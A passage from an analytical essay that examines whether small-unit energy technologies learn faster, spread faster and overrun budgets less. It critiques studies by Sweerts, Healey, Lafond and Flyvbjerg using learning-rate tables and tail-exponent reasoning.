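Small units also need infrastructure, much of which has to be built in large pieces. IIASA's *Smaller scale solutions needed for rapid progress towards emissions targets*, a press release from the Austrian research institute where several of the researchers worked, gives the examples of heat pumps that need electricity networks and electric cars that need charging stations. Wilson makes the same point about machines that capture carbon dioxide. Firms could build small ones in large numbers, but they would still need big pipelines and storage sites. Infrastructure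 that changes slowly can therefore limit how fast small units spread. Wilson and colleagues put the turnover time of boilers and consumer products in years, cars in decades and roads in centuries.

Making many small purchases takes a lot of organizing. The British government's £2 billion Green Homes Grant paid for small improvements to individual houses, which should have made it quick to carry out, but the government abruptly canceled it with most of the money unallocated. *Building back better* attributes this to bad management rather than to the size of the projects, and notes that Britain has also mismanaged very large ones, such as high-speed rail.

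### Forty-one learning rates

Sweerts and colleagues collected published learning rates for 41 energy technologies and estimated the unit size of each. When a technology had several published rates, they used the average or the rate that covered the longest period. In their fit, the learning rate falls by 1.5 percentage points for every tenfold increase in unit size, with an R² of 0.22.

The line passes through 17 percent at 10 kW and 11 percent at 100 MW, a drop of about 1.5 points for each tenfold increase in size. It therefore predicts about 18.5 percent for a 1 kW technology and about 9.5 percent for a 1 GW technology, a difference of about 9 points for a millionfold increase in size.

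If a technology's cost falls 17 percent with each doubling of capacity, it will be 2.4 percent of its starting value after 20 doublings (0.83^20). If the cost falls 11 percent per doubling, it will be 9.7 percent (0.89^20), four times as much. At the rates predicted for unit sizes of 1 kW and 1 GW, the relative costs after 20 doublings differ about eightfold.

Technologies don't stay close to the line, which makes these predictions less useful. Judging from the confidence interval that Sweerts and colleagues give for the overall average, learning rates typically differ from the line by about 8 percentage points. That is nearly as large as the 9-point difference the line predicts between 1 kW and 1 GW units. For a new technology with 1 kW units, the best guess would be a learning rate of 18.5 percent, but anything from about 2 to 35 percent would be unsurprising.

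Some of the scatter comes from the learning rates themselves, which are uncertain even for familiar technologies. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) cites one literature survey that found rates for wind power from −11 to 35 percent, and a later survey, using more recent data, that found global rates of only 2 to 8 percent. The line of Sweerts and colleagues predicts about 13 percent for a 3 MW turbine. Their chart doesn't show this uncertainty because they plotted a single value for each technology without its confidence interval.

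The two 2020 studies differ on the sign of nuclear power's learning rate. It is strongly negative in Wilson and colleagues' data. Sweerts and colleagues also include nuclear power, but the lowest rates they report are −2 percent for pumped hydroelectric storage and 1 percent for hydroelectric generation, so their rate for nuclear must be positive. The choice of countries and years probably explains the difference, but a line fitted to a few dozen points is sensitive to such choices.

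Sweerts and colleagues checked whether a technology's learning rate depends on how much of it the world has already installed. They found little or no relation, which makes it less likely that small technologies have higher learning rates merely because they are at a different stage of deployment. They still list maturity as a reason for caution, along with differences in how researchers calculate learning rates and uncertainty about what made costs fall.

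### Differences between groups of technologies

More seriously, most of the small technologies in this sample are of the same kind. Sweerts and colleagues divide the 41 technologies into three groups.

| Group | Technologies | Average learning rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand (appliances, vehicles, heating) | 18 | 20% | 6% to 39% |
| Storage (batteries, fuel cells, electrolyzers, pumped hydro) | 11 | 14% | −2% to 30% |
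| Supply (power plants, wind, solar) | 12 | 10% | 3% to 23% |

(The 3 percent minimum for supply is at odds with the 1 percent that they give elsewhere for hydroelectric generation.)

Demand technologies have the smallest units and the highest learning rates, and they make up eight of the ten technologies with rates above 20 percent. Refrigerators and power stations differ in size, but also in who buys them, how many firms compete to sell them and how regulators treat them. If any of those differences made appliances improve faster, a line fitted to all 41 points would slope downward even if size had no effect.

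Whether a technology belongs to demand, storage or supply accounts for about a fifth of the variation in learning rates, about as much as unit size does. This is a rough estimate from the averages and confidence intervals for the three groups. Group and unit size overlap, so this doesn't show that size is irrelevant, but the headline result could come largely from the contrast between household goods and power plants.

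The natural check is whether smaller technologies learn faster within each group. Sweerts and colleagues fitted separate curves to the three groups and cite the results as a reason to question comparisons across groups. They don't claim that smaller technologies learn faster in all three.

In the extremes they report, small units go with high learning rates among supply and storage technologies, but not among demand technologies. Solar panels have by far the smallest units of the supply technologies and the highest rate, at 23 percent, while hydroelectric generation has the largest units and the lowest rate. In storage, the rate is 30 percent for lithium-ion batteries for electronics and −2 percent for pumped hydro. In the demand group, central air conditioning has the highest rate, at 39 percent, though its units are large for a household appliance.

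Some independent evidence supports a size effect among supply technologies. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* covers 11 ways of generating electricity, with no appliances to complicate the comparison, and concludes that small-scale technologies such as wind and solar tend to have higher learning rates than coal and nuclear. But if the recent estimates for wind are right, much of that pattern depends on solar alone.

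Others have sometimes repeated the result without mentioning these doubts. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, included the 41 learning rates in a figure in its Sixth Assessment Report, with one line fitted to all of them. The caption contrasts small-scale technologies with "larger supply-side technologies", which conflates a difference in size with a difference in type.

### Adoption of 130 technologies

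The broadest later test, *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026), used a dataset of 130 industrial, agricultural, energy and digital technologies in 228 countries. Each data series records the adoption of one technology in one country over time. The analysis kept the 1,750 series that gave a good fit, which cover 112 technologies.

They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each series and used its steepness, k, as the measure of speed. The time a technology takes to grow from 10 percent to 90 percent of its eventual ceiling is

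growth duration = ln(81) / k ≈ 4.39 / k

The median k was 0.16, which corresponds to 27.5 years. The ceiling is whatever level adoption settles at, so a product that quickly fills a small niche counts as fast. Wilson and colleagues' diffusion time measures progress toward half of a market, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

Smaller and cheaper technologies spread faster in this dataset too. The result held when Greene and colleagues reduced each technology to its median speed, leaving 79 data points, to check that it didn't just reflect a few technologies that appear in many countries. It also held when they controlled for how democratic a country was and how capable its government was.

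However, when Greene and colleagues fitted a curve instead of a straight line, they found that the costliest technologies spread faster than those that cost slightly less. One possible reason is that governments and large companies push a few very expensive projects through, as Wilson and colleagues suggest happened with nuclear power. Greene and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no data on policies for individual technologies.

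The relationship also disappeared among technologies adopted mainly by firms, where neither unit size, nor lifetime, nor the amount of material used per dollar of value was associated with faster growth. Unit cost plausibly matters less to firms because they can borrow for a large purchase they expect to be profitable, whereas a household that can't afford one may go without. This exception matters for AI because the buyers of accelerators and data centers are mostly firms.

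Technologies that individuals adopt spread fastest overall, but when Greene and colleagues held unit size constant, individuals adopted more slowly than firms. Consumer technologies seem to spread faster because consumers buy smaller things.

The date of a technology's introduction was also a strong predictor of growth duration. Median duration fell from 44 years for the oldest technology in the dataset, commercialized in 1743, to about 7 years for the newest, commercialized in 2011. The trend held after controlling for unit size. It may be exaggerated, because a technology introduced in 2011 that needed 40 years to grow would not yet have a complete enough adoption curve to fit. Failed technologies are also largely missing, since people rarely keep adoption statistics for products that never caught on.

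Greene and colleagues also found that complex technologies spread more slowly than simple ones, and customized technologies more slowly than standardized ones, as Malhotra and Schmidt's typology would suggest. But none of Greene and colleagues' models explained more than 32 percent of the variation in speed, whatever combination of technology and country characteristics they used. Adding many more technologies and variables has not made adoption much more predictable than it was in 2020.

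Their study measured adoption rather than cost. No one appears to have run an equally broad test of unit size against learning rates outside energy. The learning rates Dahlgren collected for her dissertation come closest, but they have the same grouping problem as the 41 energy technologies. Applying the size effect on learning rates to chips or data centers therefore extends it to technologies on which researchers have barely tested it.

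## Whether small unit size causes the faster cost decline

Smaller energy technologies tend to have higher learning rates, but this doesn't establish that their size made them cheaper. A learning rate combines the effects of making more units, making larger units and the passage of time. Small technologies also differ from large ones in who buys them, how much work they need on site and how governments regulate them. Researchers can separate some of these influences, but most of their studies test whether experience lowers cost at all, which is only indirect evidence on whether small units gain more from it.

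### More units or larger units

*Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* (Pratama, Gidden and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how building more units differs from building bigger ones. A technology starts at $100 per kilowatt with 1 MW units, and doubling the number of units built lowers that cost by the same percentage as doubling their size. An industry that builds a thousand 1 MW units gets the cost down to $6 per kilowatt. If it builds 125 MW units from the start, it pays $14 per kilowatt for the first and $6 by the eighth. Both routes install a gigawatt and reach the same final cost, so a learning curve based on installed capacity shows the same learning rate for each, even though the first route involves building 125 times as many units.

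De-scaling removes the savings from larger units before calculating the learning rate. Healey (2015), in *Separating Economies of Scale and Learning Effects in Technology Cost Improvements*, describes the method, which the following invented figures illustrate. The cost per megawatt of some technology halves while its cumulative capacity doubles nine times. Its conventional learning rate is

1 − 0.5^(1/9) = 7.4 percent

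The number of units doubles only six times over the same period, because new units have become ten times as large. If the total cost of a unit grows as its size to the power s = 0.8, its cost per megawatt changes as size to the power −0.2. The tenfold growth in size would therefore have cut the cost per megawatt to 10^(−0.2), or 0.631 of its starting value, even if nobody had learned anything. That leaves a decline to 0.5/0.631, or 0.792, for everything else. Spread over six doublings of the number of units, this gives a de-scaled learning rate of

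1 − 0.792^(1/6) = 3.8 percent

Counting units instead of megawatts raises the learning rate from 7.4 to 10.9 percent, because the same cost decline is spread over fewer doublings. Removing the savings from larger units then lowers it to 3.8 percent.

Healey applied the method to 16 series of historical costs, taking s for each technology from earlier studies. De-scaling lowered the median learning rate from 6.5 percent to 2.9 percent. The conventional rate can be misleading. For Danish wind turbines, it rose from 5.6 percent in the 1980s to 11.6 percent in the 1990s, when turbines were quickly getting larger, while the de-scaled rate barely changed, from 12.3 percent to 13.1 percent.

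The table gives some of Healey's results in order of unit size.

| Technology | Unit size, start to end of series | Conventional learning rate | De-scaled learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules, worldwide | 31 to 127 W | 23% | 16% |
| Solar systems, US | 4 to 20 kW | 18% | 18% |
| Heat pumps, Switzerland | 19 to 9 kW | 14% | 21% |
| Wind turbines, Denmark | 0.04 to 0.8 MW | 8% | 11% |
| Wind turbines, US | 0.15 to 1.8 MW | 4% | 2% |
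| Geothermal power, US | 50 to 23 MW | 29% | 33% |
| Combined-cycle gas plants | 56 to 123 MW | 4% | −2% |
| Hydroelectric plants | 116 to 126 MW | 7% | 5% |
| Coal plants | 15 to 467 MW | 13% | 14% |
| Nuclear plants, OECD | 815 to 1,031 MW | 6% | 3% |

After savings from larger units are removed, the three technologies with the smallest units still have learning rates of 16 percent or more, while most of the large ones end up at 5 percent or less. If anything, removing these savings widens the gap, so they don't seem to explain why small technologies have higher learning rates.

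This conclusion depends heavily on the values of s, which are very uncertain. Published estimates for nuclear power run from 0.25, at which doubling a reactor's size would cut its cost per megawatt by 40 percent, to 1.145, at which it would raise the cost by 11 percent. Healey repeated the calculation using the published estimate with the smallest savings from size for each technology. Coal then has a de-scaled rate of 29 percent and solar modules only 19 percent, which reverses their order. These estimates are unlikely to all be right, but the ranking is clearly uncertain.

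A regression that includes both unit size and experience does not require an assumed value for s. Healey tried this and got inconclusive results, because the two variables had a correlation above 0.9 in many of the series. When units grow steadily larger as their number increases, a regression can barely separate the effect of size from the effect of experience.

De-scaling also assumes that the growth of units is separate from learning. Wilson (2012), in *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies*, found that units usually become larger only after a period, often a long one, of experimentation with many small units. If engineers can build a large turbine only because they have already built thousands of small ones, some of the savings from size result from experience, and de-scaling wrongly removes them from the estimate of learning.

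Makers of flue gas desulfurization equipment scaled up almost immediately, and costs rose. Healey suggests this may be because they were still fixing design faults on full-size equipment. Pratama and colleagues call this kind of penalty a "knowledge gap", meaning that size has grown faster than experience can support. If this explanation is right, small units are valuable early in a technology's life, even if the technology later becomes lumpy.

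### Experience or the passage of time

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, raises an objection that applies even if units never change size. Technologies also improve for reasons unrelated to how many units people have made, such as better machine tools or discoveries in other industries. A learning rate includes these improvements as if they came from experience.

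Suppose a product's output doubles every five years while its cost falls by 4.4 percent a year. Cost then falls by 20 percent with each doubling, which is a learning rate of 20 percent. Three explanations would fit these data equally well. Experience may cause the whole decline. Outside progress might instead lower the cost by 4.4 percent a year regardless of output, while sales grow because buyers are getting richer. Or outside progress might lower the cost and the lower price bring in all the new buyers, if each 1 percent cut raises sales by about 3 percent. A government that paid for extra production would lower the cost in the first case but not in the other two.

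Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out Nordhaus's argument as a short model. Let a be the yearly rate of cost decline from outside progress, b the true effect of experience, d the yearly growth of demand for reasons other than price, and ε the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If production grows exponentially, the exponent that a researcher will find by fitting Wright's law is

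fitted exponent = (a + b·d) / (d + a·ε)

Without outside progress, a is zero and the formula gives b, as it should. If experience has no effect and demand doesn't respond to price, the formula gives a/d, which is just the ratio of two growth rates. If experience has no effect and demand grows only because the price falls, it gives 1/ε. In that case, the supposed learning curve is a demand curve, because the falling price causes production to grow.

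Adding a time trend to the regression rarely solves this problem. Cumulative production is a running total, so a bad year hardly affects it, and when production grows exponentially, its logarithm is close to a straight line over time. The time trend is also a straight line, so the regression can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. According to Lafond and colleagues, some of Nordhaus's own estimates of the effect of experience changed by more than a factor of ten when he included a time trend.

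Whether solar power's cost depends on time or on cumulative production will start to matter for forecasts as growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. They expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if cost depends on time, and $12 to $15 if it depends on cumulative production.

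Nordhaus's argument doesn't by itself explain why small technologies have higher learning rates. If outside progress makes two technologies cheaper by the same percentage each year, the one that grows faster will have the lower learning rate, because it goes through more doublings in the same period. Small energy technologies tend to spread faster, so this bias should make their learning rates look lower. To produce the observed pattern, outside progress would have to reduce the costs of small technologies faster than those of large ones. That is possible, since many small technologies are appliances and electronics that can use advances made in other consumer industries.

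### Wartime production as a natural experiment

Researchers can separate the effect of experience from that of time only when production doesn't grow exponentially and demand doesn't depend on price. Lafond and colleagues found both conditions in American military production during the Second World War, which surged and later fell. Ford, for example, began producing the M-20 armored car in May 1943 and was making 400 a month by September, but output had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labor needed for each car kept falling even so, roughly in step with the rise in the total number built.

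The military also bought what it needed, largely regardless of cost. In March 1942 the War Production Board listed three criteria for placing contracts: fast delivery, keeping the best facilities free for the most difficult products, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery. Price was no longer a criterion, though the government could still favor the cheaper of two similar aircraft, so price affected purchases far less than in an ordinary market.

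Lafond and colleagues compiled three datasets and jointly estimated the effects of experience and a time trend. The learning rates below follow from their estimated exponents.

| Records | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of decline credited to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 67% |
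| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 46% |

Experience therefore accounts for roughly half of the decline. The version in the *Journal of Economic History*, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions". This is good evidence that producing more of something makes it cheaper and that conventional learning rates can overstate the effect.

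The three sets of records are not equally convincing. The labor-hour records come mostly from aircraft plants, and hours can fall because a factory buys machines, not only because its workers improve. In the contract-price records, the effect of experience is not statistically significant once the regression includes a time trend, and it disappears if each branch has its own trend. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how much of each product American firms had made before the war. They report that under any plausible estimate the time trend explains at most about 70 percent of the decline, which leaves the rest for experience.

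"Experience" in this study covers anything that grew along with a product's cumulative production, including research on how to make it. The study doesn't compare small products with large ones. If experience explains about half of the cost decline for both small and large energy technologies, their estimated learning rates are all too high, but the rates are still higher for small technologies.

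The branch that bought clothing and other common goods is an exception. Its prices rose during the war, and Lafond and colleagues left it out of their combined estimate because it differed so much from the others. Clothes are small and factories make them in huge numbers, but American firms had made so many before the war that wartime orders added few doublings of cumulative output. Small size evidently doesn't guarantee falling costs for a mature product.

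### Failures that leave no record

Researchers can calculate a learning rate only for a technology that stayed in production and whose costs were recorded. Products that didn't get cheaper often disappear before anyone collects enough data. This raises the average measured learning rate, and it could also create a false relationship between unit size and learning rate if failed technologies with small units are more likely to go unrecorded than those with large units.

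Small technologies whose costs didn't fall may be missing from the data. A company that launches an expensive new type of heater and can't cut its cost will probably drop it after a few years. A government that has started building reactors may continue even as their cost rises, and the construction costs often become public. Policy support kept nuclear power and flue gas desulfurization in the data even though their costs rose with experience. Few governments would have supported a small technology with an equally bad record for decades.

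Invented figures can show how large a gap missing records could create. Suppose learning rates average 12 percent for both small and large technologies, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If records exist for every large technology but only for small ones with learning rates above 10 percent, the recorded small technologies will average about 17 percent, 5 points more than the large ones, even though size has no effect. Actual selection is unlikely to be this strict, and nobody knows how many small technologies are missing from the records.

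This problem is smaller in the wartime records because the government listed its purchases whether or not they became cheaper. It doesn't disappear, since the handbook that Lafond and colleagues used gives no costs for most of the products. A better approach for modern technologies would be to choose a sample of products when they first go on sale, before anyone knows which will succeed, and follow all of them.

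### Traits that accompany small size

Small technologies also tend to be standardized, lightly regulated, sold to households and relatively new. Each of these traits could make costs fall faster regardless of size. For example, a product that needs no permit can change quickly. A new product can double its cumulative production in months, and its makers have more early mistakes to correct.

A regression could in principle adjust for all of this, but the published samples cover only a few dozen energy technologies, and the traits often occur together. For example, there are few large, standardized consumer products or tiny, heavily customized power plants to compare. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations leave out many variables.

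Following one technology as its units change size avoids some of these problems. Swiss heat pumps shrank from about 19 kW to 9 kW between 1983 and 2008, while their cost per kilowatt fell by more than 40 percent. However, Healey notes that early heat pumps were too large for most homes and were sold mainly for office buildings. As the units shrank, homeowners became customers, and competition for them may have lowered the price. Small units may reduce cost partly by opening a new market, in which case the benefit depends on such a market existing.

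Solar and wind farms are useful to compare because many of the same kinds of firms develop both, under similar electricity rules, and sell the same product. Baumgärtner and Farmer assembled cost data from 65 countries for solar and 68 for onshore wind, and found that solar module costs fell by about 12 percent a year and wind turbine costs by about 4 percent. The rest of the investment cost, which includes installation, permits and other equipment, also fell by about 12 percent a year for solar but did not fall for wind.

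Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that wind turbines became harder to install as they grew larger, which offset what installers learned. Solar panels stayed about the same size. This comparison is some of the more direct evidence that large units slow cost decline, because the market and the rules are fairly similar for both technologies. But it covers only two technologies, and a turbine is more complex than a panel as well as larger. The rates of cost decline are also yearly, so solar's faster decline partly reflects its faster growth.

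### Small products from large factories

Researchers can also explain a cost decline by breaking it down into physical and economic causes. They write the cost of a product as a formula with factors such as the amount of material it uses, the price of that material and the size of the factory. They then calculate how much of the total decline the change in each factor would have produced. Unlike fitting an experience curve, this method doesn't require separating the effect of cumulative production from the effect of time.

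Wilson and colleagues cite estimates that bigger factories account for over a third of the fall in solar panel costs, and bigger power plants for almost three quarters of the fall in coal power costs. Both industries saved money by building something bigger, but only the coal industry did so by enlarging the product itself, the power plant.

A solar factory is itself a lumpy investment, so part of the apparent advantage of small units comes from large factories. Panel size still matters because it lets a manufacturer use such a factory fully. A plant that makes 10 GW of solar capacity a year produces millions of identical panels, while the same capacity in nuclear power would take only about ten large reactors, too few for a production line. Small units make mass production possible, but a small product benefits little if few are sold. The effects of unit size and factory size are even harder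 to separate for computer chips.

Savings from size can also run out. In Healey's data, coal plants had a positive learning rate only between 1936 and 1973, when they were quickly getting larger. Costs fell 25 percent per doubling of capacity in that period, or 9 percent without the savings from larger plants. Costs rose after 1973. Building still larger factories may likewise save solar manufacturers little, and anyone who extends the solar learning rate into the future is assuming that other improvements will make up the difference.

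Breaking down costs shows which changes made a product cheaper, but not why firms made them. A company might build a larger factory because it had learned from experience how to run one, because a subsidy guaranteed sales or because its competitors were expanding. The share of the savings credited to each change can also depend on the method of calculation. If two improvements each halve a $100 cost, together they save $75. Whichever is counted first saves $50 and the other only $25, so researchers need a rule for dividing the total between them.

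### Learning about equipment and learning about installation

The cost of a finished project includes factory-made equipment and on-site work, which may improve through different kinds of experience. Improvements to a factory product can benefit buyers anywhere, while much of what an installer learns concerns local workers, suppliers and permits. If so, a technology with small standard units would have an advantage because a larger share of its cost is equipment, whose makers learn from orders worldwide.

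In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) examine what this implies for electrolyzers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. A project has three main costs: the stack of cells that splits the water, supporting equipment such as compressors, and engineering and construction. Factories mass-produce the stacks, so they expect improvements to spread through manufacturing. They think it reasonable to treat engineering and construction as mostly local, and supporting equipment as somewhere in between because some suppliers now sell it in standard packages.

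Cost forecasts depend heavily on whether learning is assumed to be global or local. In a hypothetical project, equipment and installation each make up half the cost, and both have a learning rate of 20 percent. After world capacity doubles six times, a country's first project would cost 26 percent of the original amount if all learning is global, but 63 percent if installers learn only from local projects. Installation would make up about four-fifths of that higher cost.

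Even equipment makers may not share everything they learn. Atouife and Jenkins point out that Chinese and Western manufacturers could end up on separate learning curves if governments restrict trade, joint ventures or the movement of skilled workers. Learning could also be separate for two types of electrolyzer, because they use different materials and production methods. Manufacturers would then gain experience with each product more slowly than if they all learned from total world production. These are assumptions for exploring possible futures, not estimates from electrolyzer data.

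The best evidence, from Baumgärtner and Farmer, suggests that installers often learn from other countries. When a country's installation and other non-module costs for solar are above the world average, most of the gap tends to close in about six or seven years. At the rate they estimate, a country that starts 50 percent above the average will be about 15 percent above it by then. They interpret this as knowledge spreading between countries. For wind, most of the gap closes in about five years.

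The wind result is a reason to doubt this interpretation. Average installation costs for wind haven't fallen, so countries installing it can't be catching up with steadily improving practice. Gaps between countries might also close because an unusually expensive year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, or because the mix of projects changes. Some gaps also persist. Atouife and Jenkins note that American households still pay much more than German or Australian ones in non-equipment costs for rooftop solar. Knowledge about installation probably does spread between countries, but slowly, and it does little to change local wages or permit rules.

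### A study that could isolate unit size

The ideal study would randomly assign buyers to get the same service from either small or large units. For instance, a group of water agencies could agree to buy desalination capacity for ten years. Half of them, chosen at random, would install many container-sized units, and the other half would install a few large plants. The agencies would fix the total capacity in advance, so falling prices couldn't increase orders. They would also speed up and slow down their orders on a set schedule, so that experience didn't rise steadily with time.

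The researchers would record equipment and installation costs separately, along with factory size and how much the design changed from one site to the next. They would keep canceled and abandoned projects in the results. They would compare the cost decline per doubling of the number of units to test whether the cost of small units falls faster with experience. To test whether small units are the better investment, they would compare the cost decline for the same total spending. Small units could show a larger decline in this second comparison just because the same spending allows more repetitions.

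One industry wouldn't be enough to establish a general rule. Learning rates for energy technologies typically differ by about 8 percentage points from what their size would predict. With that much variation, a study comparing small technologies with large ones would need about 40 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points. A study comparing small and large versions of the same technology would need fewer technologies, because many of the differences unrelated to size would cancel out.

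Nobody is likely to run such an experiment with power plants, but researchers could get part of the way with the wartime records. These already include production and unit costs for 523 products, under demand that depended little on price. A researcher could let the effect of experience vary with unit cost:

change in log cost = −a · time − (b + c · log unit cost) · change in log experience

Unit cost here would be the cost at the start of the war, and a negative value of c would mean that expensive products gained less from each doubling. Each product has only two cost figures, so the estimate would have to pool many products. Comparing boats with ships and light vehicles with heavy ones would be more informative than comparing bullets with bombers, which differ in complexity as well as size. The researcher would also need to know the factories' sizes, since otherwise the savings from a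 big ammunition plant would be mistaken for a benefit of small bullets.

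## Cost overruns on modular and custom-built projects

Small units may also make projects more predictable, a benefit that learning rates don't capture. A learning rate describes how cost changes as production grows, while a cost overrun is the amount by which a single project exceeds its budget. Costs can rise from one plant to the next without any overruns if the company budgets for the increases. A company can also halve its costs over ten plants and still go over budget on every one because it expected costs to fall faster.

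Writers on nuclear power often don't distinguish between two meanings of "cost escalation." Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues note in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* that the term can mean either that newer plants cost more than older ones or that one plant's cost rises during construction.

Learning can still affect cost overruns. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*, which summarizes research by the energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool and others, reports that solar projects that ran late tended to cost less, probably because panel prices fell during construction.

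An overrun also depends on how realistic the budget was. Flyvbjerg, quoted in the Grist article, says the large projects that win approval are those whose promoters most successfully understate costs and exaggerate benefits, and these aren't necessarily the best projects. A type of project with big overruns may therefore be hard to build, habitually underbudgeted, or both.

### Eleven thousand projects

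In their study of modular natives, Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared final costs with budgets for 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. They divided each project's actual cost by the estimate at the final investment decision, after adjusting for inflation, so a ratio of 1.5 means that a project cost 50 percent more than estimated.

The table gives their results for 13 of the 23 types.

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
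|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Mining | 886 | 27% | 17% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology (IT) | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
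| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues call the first four types "modular natives", meaning that their basic building blocks were modular from conception. The 612 projects of these types went over budget by 12 percent on average, compared with 54 percent for the other 10,399. Costs exceeded the budget by more than half in 8.3 percent of the modular natives and 18.7 percent of the rest.

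### What a tail exponent below 1 means

The two groups also differ in how quickly very large overruns become rare. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured this with a tail exponent, α, by fitting a distribution in which the chance that a project's cost ratio exceeds x is

P(ratio > x) = constant · x^(−α)

They estimate α at 2.63 for modular natives and 0.97 for the others. These values imply that a modular-native project is about one-sixth as likely to exceed eight times its budget as to exceed four times, while any other project is about half as likely.

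The exponent matters for prediction because a value of 1 or less implies an infinite average. If α = 1, half as many projects cost eight to sixteen times their budget as cost four to eight times, but their cost-to-budget ratios are twice as large, so both ranges add the same amount to the average. Each further doubling adds that amount again, so the average grows without limit. At α = 2.63, each range adds only about a third as much as the one before, so the average is finite.

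When the exponent is below 1, the average overrun in any real sample is finite but doesn't settle down as the sample grows, because sooner or later a project is extreme enough to shift it. A planner who set aside a reserve equal to the average past overrun would be relying on a number that depended mostly on whether the sample included such a project. Overruns can't grow without limit in practice, since owners eventually cancel a project or run out of money, but past averages are still a poor guide to future overruns.

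The exponent also depends on where the tail begins. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected data on 5,392 IT projects, including both budgets and final costs for 4,677. The median project met its budget, but the average ratio of final cost to budget was 1.8. The largest ratio, about 280, came from a small software customization that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

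The 2022 study defines the exponent so that it is one higher than in the 2026 study. On the 2026 scale, the exponent is 2.2 for all projects that went over budget and 1.3 for those that cost more than twice their budget. The average is finite at both of these cutoffs, but it becomes infinite when the exponent drops below 1, which happens at a cutoff somewhere between about 7 and 19 times the budget.

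The 0.97 in the 2026 study can't apply to every project that went over budget. If it did, about two thirds of the over-budget projects in the larger group would have exceeded their budgets by more than half, but the actual share is at most 39 percent.

### How much of the gap is due to modularity

Flyvbjerg and colleagues ranked the 23 types by average overrun, noticed that those at the top were modular, and then classed the top four as modular natives. If engineers who hadn't seen the results had picked these four as the most modular, the match would have been strong evidence, because there are 8,855 ways to choose four types out of 23. The evidence is much weaker because the choice came after the ranking, and any grouping that puts the four best performers together will show a gap.

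Flyvbjerg had already used solar power as an example of modular construction in 2021, so the choice wasn't arbitrary. But the boundary falls between pipelines, with an average ratio of 1.14, and roads, with 1.15. Flyvbjerg and colleagues exclude roads because they involve a lot of custom work. If they do, that work seems to have made almost no difference to how far roads went over budget.

Pipelines also account for 437 of the 612 projects in the modular group and 42 of the 51 that overran by more than half. Without them, the average overrun falls to about 8 percent, but only 175 solar, wind and transmission projects remain, nine of which overran by more than half.

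IT projects make up more than half of the comparison group. Without them, the group's average cost overrun falls from 54 percent to about 33 percent, which halves the gap with modular natives. The share of projects that went over budget by more than 50 percent stays at about 19 percent. A few extreme IT projects therefore explain much of the difference in averages, but not the difference in how often large overruns happen.

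The tail exponents are the weakest part of the argument. In related work, the same team found that IT was the only one of the 23 types with an exponent of 1 or less. When researchers pool types with different exponents, the type with the lowest exponent supplies most of the extreme cases, so the pooled exponent moves toward that type's value. The pooled exponent of 0.97 therefore mainly reflects IT projects. It doesn't show that bridges, mines and railways have an infinite average overrun, or support Flyvbjerg and colleagues' conclusion that modular and other projects fall under two fundamentally different kinds of risk.

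The IT results may still support modularity in another way. The 2022 study suggests that extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, and its computer simulation showed how a problem in one part could set off a chain reaction in others. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), a companion study by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, also suggests that custom design and hasty decisions cause overruns, and that modularity is part of the remedy. Neither study measured how modular the actual projects were. If this explanation is right, the risk of extreme overruns depends on how tightly a project's parts are connected rather than how big they are, and being digital does not protect a project from it.

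The statistical tests don't resolve these problems. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference in large overruns. Their printed test statistic, 4.55, would normally give a p-value of about 0.03 for a comparison of two groups, though comparing 8.3 and 18.7 percent directly does give one far below 0.001. Such tests treat the 11,011 projects as independent evidence about modularity, but modularity varies only between project types in this study, so the comparison is really between four types and nineteen.

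Flyvbjerg and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They used two broad groups because there is no accepted scale for modularity. They compared modular natives with all other projects, not just the Olympics and nuclear plants, so that critics couldn't accuse them of picking the worst cases. They also found that the pattern of overruns didn't depend on the source of the data, the size and length of projects, the year of completion or the list of project types.

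They acknowledge that they ran these checks mainly on the 23 types, not on the two groups. They think this doesn't weaken the result, because combining types reduces statistical power, which makes a difference harder to detect. That would be a good answer if they had chosen the groups in advance, but combining types after ranking them by outcome can create a difference.

They also caution against fully accepting a theory based on one dataset and one study, and ask other researchers to repeat the test with better data. They particularly want data on more solar, wind and transmission projects, and on other modular types such as batteries and data centers. They therefore classify data centers as modular natives before having any evidence on their overruns.

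### The record of power projects

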